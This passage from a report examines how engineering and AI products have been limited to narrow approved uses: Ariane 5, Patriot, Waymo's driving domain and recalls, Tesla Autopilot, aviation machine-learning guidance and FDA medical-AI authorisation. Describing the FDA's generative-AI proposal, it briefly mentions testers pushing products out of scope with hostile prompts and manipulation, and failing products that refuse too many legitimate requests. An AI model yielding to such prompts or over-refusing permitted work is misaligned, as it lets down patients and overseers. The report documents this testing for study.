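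Nobody was generally responsible for keeping NT in its evaluated configuration. The NSA examined the product, not the offices that used it, and a private company could connect its server to a network without asking anyone. Government sites had officials who approved installations, but the GCN interview suggests that at least one of them relied on the rating itself.

### Two systems outside their assumed conditions

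The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of the inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4. The software, part of the unit that measured the rocket's position and motion, converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large. The backup unit, which ran the same software, failed first, and the active unit failed in the same way a moment later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened.

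The limit had been reasonable for Ariane 4. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, and because they believed, correctly for Ariane 4, that physics or a large safety margin would keep the values in range.

The project partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier was therefore not required to check its assumption against the new rocket, and nobody tested the unit on the ground in a simulated Ariane 5 flight. The board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault. It also found that the volume of documentation had effectively hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. In ISO 26262 terms, the part's maker had left an important assumption out of the safety manual, and the integrator had not tested the part in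 the new vehicle. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5. Engineers had kept it running because, on Ariane 4, it could help restart the countdown after a late hold.

The Patriot air-defence system failed after users ran it for much longer than its designers expected. The designers had built it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, and assumed that a battery would move often and run for only a few hours at a time. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours when an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office reported its investigation in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

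Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get the time in seconds. Because 0.1 has no exact binary form, the software used a value cut to fit a 24-bit register, which made each tick about 0.000000095 seconds too short. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds. The radar confirmed a target by searching where the software predicted it would be next. The timing error shifted that search by 687 metres, and the battery never engaged the Scud.

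The Army already knew about the problem from Israeli data, which two weeks earlier had shown a significant drift after only eight hours. Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries that long, but they had a correction written anyway. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, without specifying how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which would have taken a minute or two, would have reset the clock.

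### When limits hold

These cases suggest that trained operators, revocable licences, physical or procedural barriers, and inspectors help keep use within a limit. The cases are few and were not chosen at random. Inquiries are not held when users respect a limit, so the accidents are better evidence of how limits fail than of how often they fail.

Training does less than one might hope. The Patriot crews were trained soldiers who wanted the system to work, but they had no specific time limit. A crew can follow a rule like "restart every eight hours", and a commander can check it, but both have to guess what "very long" means. Operators also need to know the reason for a rule. Bitsch and colleagues draw on a psychological study of the Chernobyl disaster to explain why people break safety rules: the purpose is unclear, the rule makes work harder, and after a few violations without bad consequences,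 breaking it becomes routine.

Experts can also exceed a limit without noticing. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi et al., 2009) discusses software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Its designers meant it only to draw attention to areas that a reader might overlook, so the absence of a mark was not meant as evidence that a patient was healthy. The researchers found evidence that readers nevertheless relied on the software more heavily when a cancer was hard to detect. This could happen even among readers who said they distrusted it.

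A licence gives users a reason to remember a limit if the limit is one of its terms. A drone operator authorised to fly over farmland breaks the conditions of its permission to fly if it flies over a suburb. A company that connected its C2-rated server to a network faced no penalty. Doctors would lose a great deal if they lost their licences, but those licences generally allow them to prescribe off-label.

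Barriers seem to be the most dependable of the four, because they work even when everyone has forgotten the limit or never knew it. A timer that forced a restart would probably have kept Patriot's clock error small. On Ariane 5, a range check on the velocity value could have prevented the shutdown, if engineers had also decided what the unit should do when the check failed. SORA's containment rules likewise require a means of stopping drones that leave their permitted airspace. Barriers suit limits that a machine can easily measure, such as running time or altitude.

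An inspector is most useful for limits that a machine can't check and for assumptions that the maker has overlooked, but the inspector has to look at the system in use. The NSA's evaluators studied NT closely but couldn't see how customers used it afterwards. Railway assessors judge the generic product and then each particular installation, so they have a chance to find a condition that nobody has met.

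Inspection also costs money for as long as the product is in use. The CAA sets its drone fees to cover later oversight and enforcement as well as the initial assessment, and it plans a substantial increase in oversight. It can oversee operators partly because it knows who they are, since every applicant needs an operator ID before starting. Railways are few and easy to find, but Microsoft sold NT to anyone who wanted it, so an inspector would first have had to identify its users.

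## How have self-driving cars and aircraft software been limited to make approval possible?

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in American cities, owns all its cars and knows where they are, so it can bar the whole fleet at once from driving on a particular road, in a particular city or in a particular kind of weather. Tesla sold its driver-assistance system to private owners, who could use it in many places besides those specified in the manual. Aviation regulators have moved more slowly than either company, and plan to start with machine-learning models that cannot change in service and whose failure would do little harm.

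### Writing the boundary and noticing it

For an invented robotaxi, the operational design domain (ODD) might look like this:

| Condition | Stated limit | How the car can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 60 square miles of one city | Compares its position with a stored boundary |
| Roads | City streets, no freeways | Looks up the road in its map |
| Speed | Up to 45 mph | Measures its own speed |
| Time | 5 a.m. to midnight | Reads a clock |
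| Weather | No snow, no heavy rain, at least 150 metres' visibility | Uses forecasts, a rain sensor and the range its cameras and lasers achieve |
| Temporary hazards | No flooded roads or closed lanes | Has to recognise water, cones and signs |

Conventional software can enforce the limits in the first four rows, mostly before the trip starts, by refusing a destination or choosing another route. The conditions in the last two rows can change during a trip, and the car may need a neural network to detect the change. A driverless car then has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling over. A system with a person at the wheel, such as Mercedes's Drive Pilot, can instead return control to the driver.

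Stopping also creates hazards. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) records that San Diego's transit authority objected to Waymo's expansion partly because stalled cars might block trolley tracks, and that it cited a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco.

A list of separate limits also fails to restrict combinations of conditions. Suppose engineers have tested the robotaxi at up to 45 mph on dry roads and up to 25 mph in the heaviest rain they allow. Separate limits on speed and rainfall would permit 45 mph in that rain, which nobody has tested. Drawing a straight line between the two tested extremes would permit about 35 mph in moderate rain, which may still be too fast if the road loses most of its grip in the first few minutes of rain.

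Christensen and colleagues avoid drawing such lines by building the boundary from recorded data. Each recorded condition gives a new condition x a score, which is 1 if the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they grow less alike. The scores from N recordings combine as

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

A condition that scores 0.5 against each of two recordings gets 0.75 overall, and it counts as inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold based on how often they will tolerate wrongly excluding a good condition. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, the method narrows the reach of whichever recording contributed most, and repeats this until every such condition falls below a set limit. The researchers left neural-network detectors out of their comparison because such a detector would need its own training, assurance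 and ODD.

### Conditions that matter to a network

People still have to choose what to record, and Ryan and McDermid doubt that they will choose well. Fog or rain may not affect a network in the same way as a human driver, and a network may fail on something no driver would notice. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software kept changing its classification of her, losing information about her path as it did so, and did not warn the distracted safety driver. Limiting the car to certain roads, weather and hours would probably not have excluded an encounter with a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

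They propose probing the trained network to find where it fails, then adding protection around the gaps that matter. They would retrain it only if a gap is dangerous and nothing else can cover it, because retraining may change the network's real domain and force engineers to redo the safety analysis. They say they don't know how feasible this is, but they argue that tightening the written ODD or testing more rare cases at best closes a few more gaps, at a cost that may be out of proportion to the benefit. If so, a maker can narrow the intended use in human terms and still face many unexpected, expensive failures within it.

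Engineers can also divide an ODD into "micro ODDs", smaller regions with their own rules. Bloomfield and Rushby list them among the ways to reduce a system's reliance on AI perception. A car travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph) stops in 64 metres if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road, but it needs 450 metres on ice, where it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If an ODD included both surfaces, a single safe following distance would have to allow for ice even when the road was dry. With a micro ODD for each surface, the car can follow more closely on dry roads, and its maker can get approval for dry roads first.

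If a car's operational design domain (ODD) is divided into micro ODDs, the car has to detect which one it is in, and mistaking ice for wet asphalt could be fatal. The maker also needs evidence for every micro ODD in which it lets the car operate, so dividing the domain mostly lets the maker postpone the hard ones.

### Waymo's expansion, one limit at a time

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and in October 2020 the company opened driverless rides to the general public in some Phoenix suburbs that it had mapped in detail. It has since expanded the service in steps. Waymo runs closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads before a launch, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo's posts from the summer of 2026 show that in the later stages it tests cars with a specialist at the wheel, then offers driverless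 trips to employees, and then opens the service to the public. In Dallas, the company admitted people from a waiting list in February and everyone in August, but still did not offer freeway trips. Age limits also differ by place. A 13-year-old in Nashville can ride alone if a parent links the accounts, while an account holder in California must be at least 18.

California approves each widening of the ODD separately. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars are safe enough for the roads in question, and Waymo may not enter a new area until the DMV has approved an amended application. The Public Utilities Commission then reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers. Huneycutt gives the dates for the commission's part:

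| What Waymo asked to cover | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 Dec 2022 | 10 Aug 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 | 42 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | 26 Mar 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 28 Jan 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 198 |

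The first approval took the longest, as expected if later applications reuse earlier material, but the fourth took almost five times as long as the second. Commission staff had asked for more information on how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during a major disruption. They rejected two protests from San Diego about public transport, taxi drivers' jobs and local control because these issues were outside the scope of the review.

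### What the crash figures cover

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of about 58. By the same comparison, they had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, or 0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77.

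The comparison is carefully designed. The human figures come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates, and analysts weight them towards the districts where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, they also adjust for the roughly 32% that nobody reports to the police. They don't adjust for unreported crashes in the serious-injury figures, which probably makes Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. Waymo does the analysis itself, but it uses federally required crash reports and peer-reviewed methods, and it publishes the data.

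Some differences remain. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, and it cannot be adjusted for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. It covers only surface streets in cities with little or no snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also noted that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. That is a reason not to apply the figures elsewhere, but it matters less when judging an approval with the same limits.

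Results also vary within the ODD. On the mix of streets Waymo uses, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. The reduction is 48% for rear-end crashes and 96% for crashes at intersections. An average over five cities is therefore a poor guide to results in a sixth city and cannot predict results on freeways.

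### Closed lanes on an open freeway

In November 2025 Waymo became the first company in the US to offer the public driverless freeway rides (eWeek, *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*). It stopped them six months later, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. In June 2026 it filed a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect, for 3,871 driving systems, according to the federal vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). The cars began returning to freeways in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*).

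The problem came back, and Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November another Waymo car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November. The company then also withdrew from freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction.

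Waymo has filed at least five recalls since December 2025, and in three of them it first responded by narrowing the ODD.

| Recall | What the cars did | First response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moved off before a school bus had finished loading or unloading | New software |
| May 2026 | Drove into standing water | Tighter weather limits and new maps |
| June 2026 | Entered closed freeway construction zones | No freeways |
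| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeways |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | New software |

Waymo had updated every affected car before it filed the report in the school-bus case (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The flooding recall covered 3,791 systems (NHTSA, 2026). It followed an incident on 20 April in which an empty car encountered a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Each of the November recalls appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and Rivers reports that Waymo was still working on a final remedy for the closed lanes.

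Being able to shrink the ODD overnight is a safety benefit, but the incidents also show that a car can leave its ODD without crossing any line on its map. Software can reliably exclude all freeways, but excluding a freeway lane that a road crew closed an hour ago depends on the same perception that failed. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a partial solution in the state's updated rules. Officials dealing with a public safety incident can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or stay out of. If they declare it in time, the car needs only its position to comply.

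### Tesla's limit in the manual

Tesla's Autopilot combined cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane while a human watches the road. Tesla restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads in its manual, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Traffic could cross that highway at junctions, so it was not the kind of road Tesla had designed the system for.

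The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such crashes and can recommend changes but not order them. In 2017 it asked Tesla and five other carmakers to add safeguards restricting these systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to develop better ways to detect whether the driver was paying attention. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash at Delray Beach, Florida. Tesla told investigators that operating limits did not apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. The NTSB repeated its recommendations in 2020 and complained that Tesla was the only one of the six companies that had not replied.

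Carmakers could enforce limits on use in 2017, when General Motors launched its Super Cruise system. The system worked only on divided highways that the company had mapped, and a camera checked that the driver was looking ahead.

NHTSA, which can order recalls, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the US. The recall's software update made warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention when Autosteer was used off controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. The update did not confine Autosteer to the roads named in the manual.

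In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because updated cars kept crashing. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 death in Key Largo, where a driver using Autopilot had gone through a T-junction while reaching for a dropped phone. The jury put most of the blame on him but still held Tesla liable for about $243 million.

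### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators grade software by the worst thing its failure could cause. Under the standard DO-178C, developers must meet 71 objectives for level A software, whose failure could bring down the aircraft, and 26 for level D software, whose failure would have only a minor effect. Many of the objectives require engineers to trace code back to written requirements, which they cannot do for the millions of numbers inside a neural network. The first neural networks are therefore easier to get approved if they perform less critical functions.

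In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Test results for a frozen model still apply once it is flying, and each new version can go through assurance before release. The agency proposes to start with lower-risk applications and use the experience to decide what to allow next.

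In Europe, EASA published guidance in 2024 that likewise assumes training ends before the model enters service. Developers have to define the model's ODD, show that their training and test data cover it, and monitor whether inputs stay inside it during flight. EASA also sorts applications by the role left to people. The guidance covers AI that assists a human or works in a team with one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

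Suppose a camera system uses a neural network to help a pilot line up with a runway. Its operational design domain (ODD) might be limited to daylight, visibility above five kilometres, paved runways with standard markings, and a normal angle of approach. A conventional monitor would compare the network's output with the aircraft's satellite position and switch off the display if the two disagreed. The pilot could then land without it. If the same network steered the aircraft in cloud, when nobody could see the runway, the developer would need much stronger evidence that it was safe.

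In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal to turn its guidance into detailed specifications, and opened it to comment until February 2026. The proposal covers the same two categories of AI, and EASA planned a second one to apply the specifications to particular fields of aviation. Neither proposal changes the rules until EASA adopts a final text. Industry bodies in the US and Europe were then still drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard for developing machine-learning products. These rules have no service record comparable to Waymo's, so the case for them rests mainly on engineering argument.

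### Whether the limits saved money

Waymo's figures are strong evidence that its cars are safe within set limits, but weak evidence about cost. Waymo needed eleven years and a very large investment to offer its first public driverless rides in a few suburbs, though much of that effort went into making a car that could drive at all. It then grew from one metropolitan area to 15 in the next six years, which suggests that evidence from one city reduces the work for the next, but the company may simply have had more money and more cars. The California dates don't show which explanation is right, because they measure how long one agency spent on passenger protection and leave out the hours Waymo's engineers spent on the DMV application.

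Starting with a narrow use also creates later work that would not show up in a comparison of first approvals. Waymo has to map, test and seek permission again for each addition, and on freeways it has had to gather evidence, launch, withdraw and repair twice within about a year. The number of objectives in DO-178C measures the reduction in work more directly, since moving from level A to level D removes 45 of 71. But the objectives differ greatly in difficulty, and the reduction comes from giving the software a less important job.

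Tesla used the cheapest limit of all, a few sentences in a manual, which saved it the expense of mapping roads and locking the feature to them. A recall and a verdict later offset some of those savings, and the approach contributed to deaths and injuries on the road.

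## How has medical AI been approved for narrow uses?

By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. Most limits on medical software are written in a manual, like Tesla's, but the FDA reviews evidence for the stated use before a product goes on sale. This review works well for software that does one job, such as reading one kind of scan, but badly for generative AI, which produces text or images in reply to open-ended requests.

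### One indication at a time

The FDA authorises a device for its "indications for use", which name the condition and the patients, and often the user and the equipment. The agency requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, and demands more rigorous testing for riskier devices (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). A maker can take one of three main routes to authorisation.

| Route | Typical device | What the maker has to show |
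|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to one already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that earlier device, called the predicate |
| De Novo | A new kind, with low or moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, on its own evidence |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence |

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route. The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. A narrow claim therefore makes a matching predicate easier to find, in addition to reducing the testing. A De Novo device has no predicate but can become one for later products.

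### IDx-DR: one disease, one camera

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose vision each year. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend, so the maker designed IDx-DR for the primary-care clinics these patients already visit. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software reports that the patient needs to see an eye specialist, that the patient should be retested later, or that the pictures are too poor to judge.

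The FDA's decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the system to adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. The decision covers only "more than mild" retinopathy and pictures from one camera, the Topcon NW400. The warnings rule out using the system to screen for glaucoma or diabetes.

The trial followed those limits closely. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report enrolling 900 such patients at ten primary-care sites. For part of the study, they sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find more cases of disease. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. A professional photographer then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of retinal thickness, which three expert readers graded without seeing the software's result.

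The researchers could compare both results for 819 patients. IDx-DR caught 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease. Adjusted for how patients were recruited, its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it caught) was 87.2%, against a target of 85%. It correctly passed 556 of the other 621, and its adjusted specificity was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. Another 40 patients had no expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

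Those results still compare well with direct examination by ophthalmologists, which detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard in three earlier studies. IDx-DR also identified all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. The researchers attribute the lower sensitivity in the clinic partly to novices taking the pictures and partly to a stricter reference standard, which covered more of the retina. A cheaper study on stored images would have overstated how well the product worked in a clinic.

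Leaving out glaucoma probably saved a great deal of work. Eleven of the 819 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. The researchers would have needed nearly 15,000 participants to find as many people with that sign as they found with retinopathy, unless they recruited such patients deliberately.

Some later extensions required new clinical evidence. The maker wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye and covers less of the retina, so in 2023 it ran a new prospective study at eight primary-care sites, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. A software update required less evidence. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the maker showed that the new version performed about as well as the first, with a sensitivity of 87.7% compared with 87.4%.

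Competitors have also had to pay for testing. The 2018 decision requires makers of similar software to test its accuracy under the expected conditions of use and to measure how results vary with the operator and the camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

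### UpDoc: a language model that does not set the dose

Whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI depends on what counts as generative AI. In December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Its maker calls it the first cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models. A doctor enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-sugar targets and the rule for changing the dose. The patient reports readings by voice or text, and the app replies with an instruction. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

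The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* does not mention a language model, which may be why the spokesperson could still say "none". The predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin-dosing system with the same intended use. The summary's entry for clinical studies is "Not applicable". UpDoc's maker instead supplied usability studies with patients and clinicians, a risk analysis and software test records. The FDA also approved six kinds of future change in advance, such as adding Spanish or Mandarin, provided the dosing logic stays deterministic.

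UpDoc's maker thus narrowed both the product's purpose and the language model's job. Errors in the conversation can still cause harm. If a patient reports a reading of 140 and the model records 240, the algorithm will correctly calculate the dose for 240. The public summary gives no error rate for such mistakes.

### Narrow claims or thin evidence?

IDx-DR and UpDoc both have narrow indications, but only IDx-DR's maker ran a clinical trial to get its product authorised. UpDoc's maker avoided that expense because a similar device was already legally on the market (a predicate). A low approval cost therefore doesn't prove that narrowing a product's indications made its safety cheap to demonstrate.

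Very few trials appear to have tested whether AI devices improve patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, 12 to peer-reviewed publications, and three to results on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or hospital readmission.

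The researchers' method probably missed some trials. They used software to extract trial numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, some of which could not be read in full, and ran automated PubMed searches for each device's name together with words such as "mortality". Both searches could miss a trial if the FDA page did not link to it and its published abstract used other words. The researchers did not look systematically for unregistered studies, and could not see tests that companies keep private. They found only three registered trials for 1,059 radiology devices, which looks like an undercount. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the gap may be common to medical devices in general.

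Most devices would lack such a trial even if the count were much larger, but many makers never claimed that their devices improve outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues class diagnostic accuracy as a surrogate outcome, so IDx-DR's trial would not meet their standard. Its maker claimed that the system detects retinopathy, so the benefit to patients has to be inferred from other research. That inference is fairly safe because there is good evidence that detecting retinopathy early helps. It is weaker for a product that detects something doctors can't treat, or that produces so many alerts that doctors stop reading them.

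A maker that claims little for its device can justifiably leave out a patient-outcome trial if buyers understand how narrow the claim is, but it still needs good evidence for that claim. The 510(k) route risks letting poor evidence through because a device can rely on a predicate that relied on an earlier one, and Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that gaps in evidence pass down such chains. They cite a separate analysis of 950 authorised AI devices in which 6% were associated with recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

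### Statements that leave the limit open

Buyers often can't tell what a maker has claimed. In *How AI should be used in radiology* (2024), van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues checked the intended-use statements of 139 radiology products on sale in Europe for the six elements on ISO's list. Only seven statements had all six, and 78 had three or fewer.

| Element | Statements that included it, out of 139 |
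|---|---|
| Operating principle | 116 |
| Part of the body | 115 |
| Medical indication | 89 |
| User | 81 |
| Patient population | 29 |
| Environment | 24 |

Makers usually named the body part and the method, which are hard to leave out when describing a product. They mostly left out the patients and the setting. Limits on these would do the most to prevent misuse but might also reduce sales. Under the MHRA guidance, a maker that doesn't specify the patients should have to supply evidence for the largest possible population. If such a maker tested only part of that population, its product was approved for more patients than the evidence covered.

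Disclaimers contradicted the product's own claims in 13 of the 56 statements that had them. One maker said that its chest X-ray software lists and locates suspected abnormalities, but also that nobody should use it to diagnose patients or help decide on their care. Hospitals seem to have little other use for such a list. A disclaimer like this limits the maker's responsibility without describing a use that anyone could follow. Even a clear statement doesn't ensure that hospitals keep to the intended use, since they have used stroke-triage software beyond its clearance.

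The vendors supplied the statements in 2022 for a public website, and their full technical files may have been more complete. Vendors of another 46 products did not respond. Most of the products still had certificates under Europe's older medical-device rules. Under the newer rules, 10 of 32 statements (31%) named the patient population, compared with 19 of 107 (18%) under the older ones.

### The FDA considers examining AI like a doctor

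The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, explores how to assess products with far broader inputs and outputs. It is neither guidance nor draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the paper's reason for a new approach, which is that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be so large that testing a representative sample is impractical.

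The officials would grade each function on two scales. The first measures how independently the software acts, in order from giving information to directing the user, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The second measures how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison-ivy rash would get a low grade, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain would get a high one. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the grade. Reviewers would also assess whole conversations, because a chatbot may begin with general information and end by telling the patient what to do.

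The maker would then put the product through a "competency-based" assessment, modelled on how doctors are trained and licensed. The first stage would be a set of benchmarks, chosen from ten areas according to the product's use and risk. The areas include clinical knowledge, dose calculations, recognising emergencies, and performance across dialects and levels of literacy. In another area, testers would try to push the product outside its scope with hostile prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations. The product would also fail if it refused too many legitimate requests.

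The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms:

- running the product on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", in which it works alongside real care but nobody acts on its output
- consultations with actors trained to play patients
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a prospective study

Not every product would need a prospective study. For many, the officials suggest comparing performance with that of a panel of qualified clinicians or a "median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*.

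Under this approach, a maker would still state an intended use, and the FDA would assess the finished product, not just the underlying model. The main change is in how the assessor infers performance in use from test results. IDx-DR's trial sampled the kind of patients the system would be used on, so its error rates apply to them fairly directly. A benchmark samples skills, and the assessor assumes that a product with those skills will handle untested cases. Medical examiners assume the same about doctors, but they have decades of experience of how exam results relate to practice. Language models have no comparable record, and they can answer a difficult question correctly but fail on an easy one that a patient words oddly.

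Many device makers will build on a model from another company and may know little about how that company trained it. The officials therefore suggest voluntary "master files", in which a model developer would confidentially give the FDA details such as the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare and how it will announce updates. With permission, a device maker could refer to the file without seeing it. One lawyer compared this with drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA its ingredients without telling the drug company. But capsules change less often than AI models, and an update by the model developer could alter a medical product whose maker had changed nothing. A master file would not count as approval of the model for any use, and developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

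### More uncertainty before sale

The officials ask whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Of their proposals, this one would affect cost the most. Makers would periodically rerun benchmarks, watch for declining performance and have clinicians review a sample of real outputs.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before launch measures one version of the software on one group of patients, when the company has no revenue, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also welcomed the attention to monitoring in the MedTech Dive report, but her reason was that she considers current standards too loose. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that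 the FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

Monitoring finds rare errors slowly. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, and clinicians review one conversation in 100. On average, a million conversations will take place before a reviewer sees a dangerous one, and by then about 100 patients will have received such advice. Monitoring would work much better for common errors, or if reviewers could pick out the risky conversations. Relying on monitoring in place of a trial would certainly reduce the maker's costs before launch, but partly by exposing patients to risks that a trial might have revealed.

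The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the agency to refine them (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products.

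Critics say the paper leaves the hardest work undone. Lenz regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as new names for established kinds of testing. She also points out that the officials do not explain how a maker should specify what a product with variable outputs is supposed to do, which has to be done before any pass mark is set. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) observes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each combination of independence and harm would require. The paper also doesn't settle which software counts as a medical device, and many companies currently choose administrative or other functions that are exempt from device rules. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over products that can do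 a doctor's job.

### Starting small in Britain and Utah

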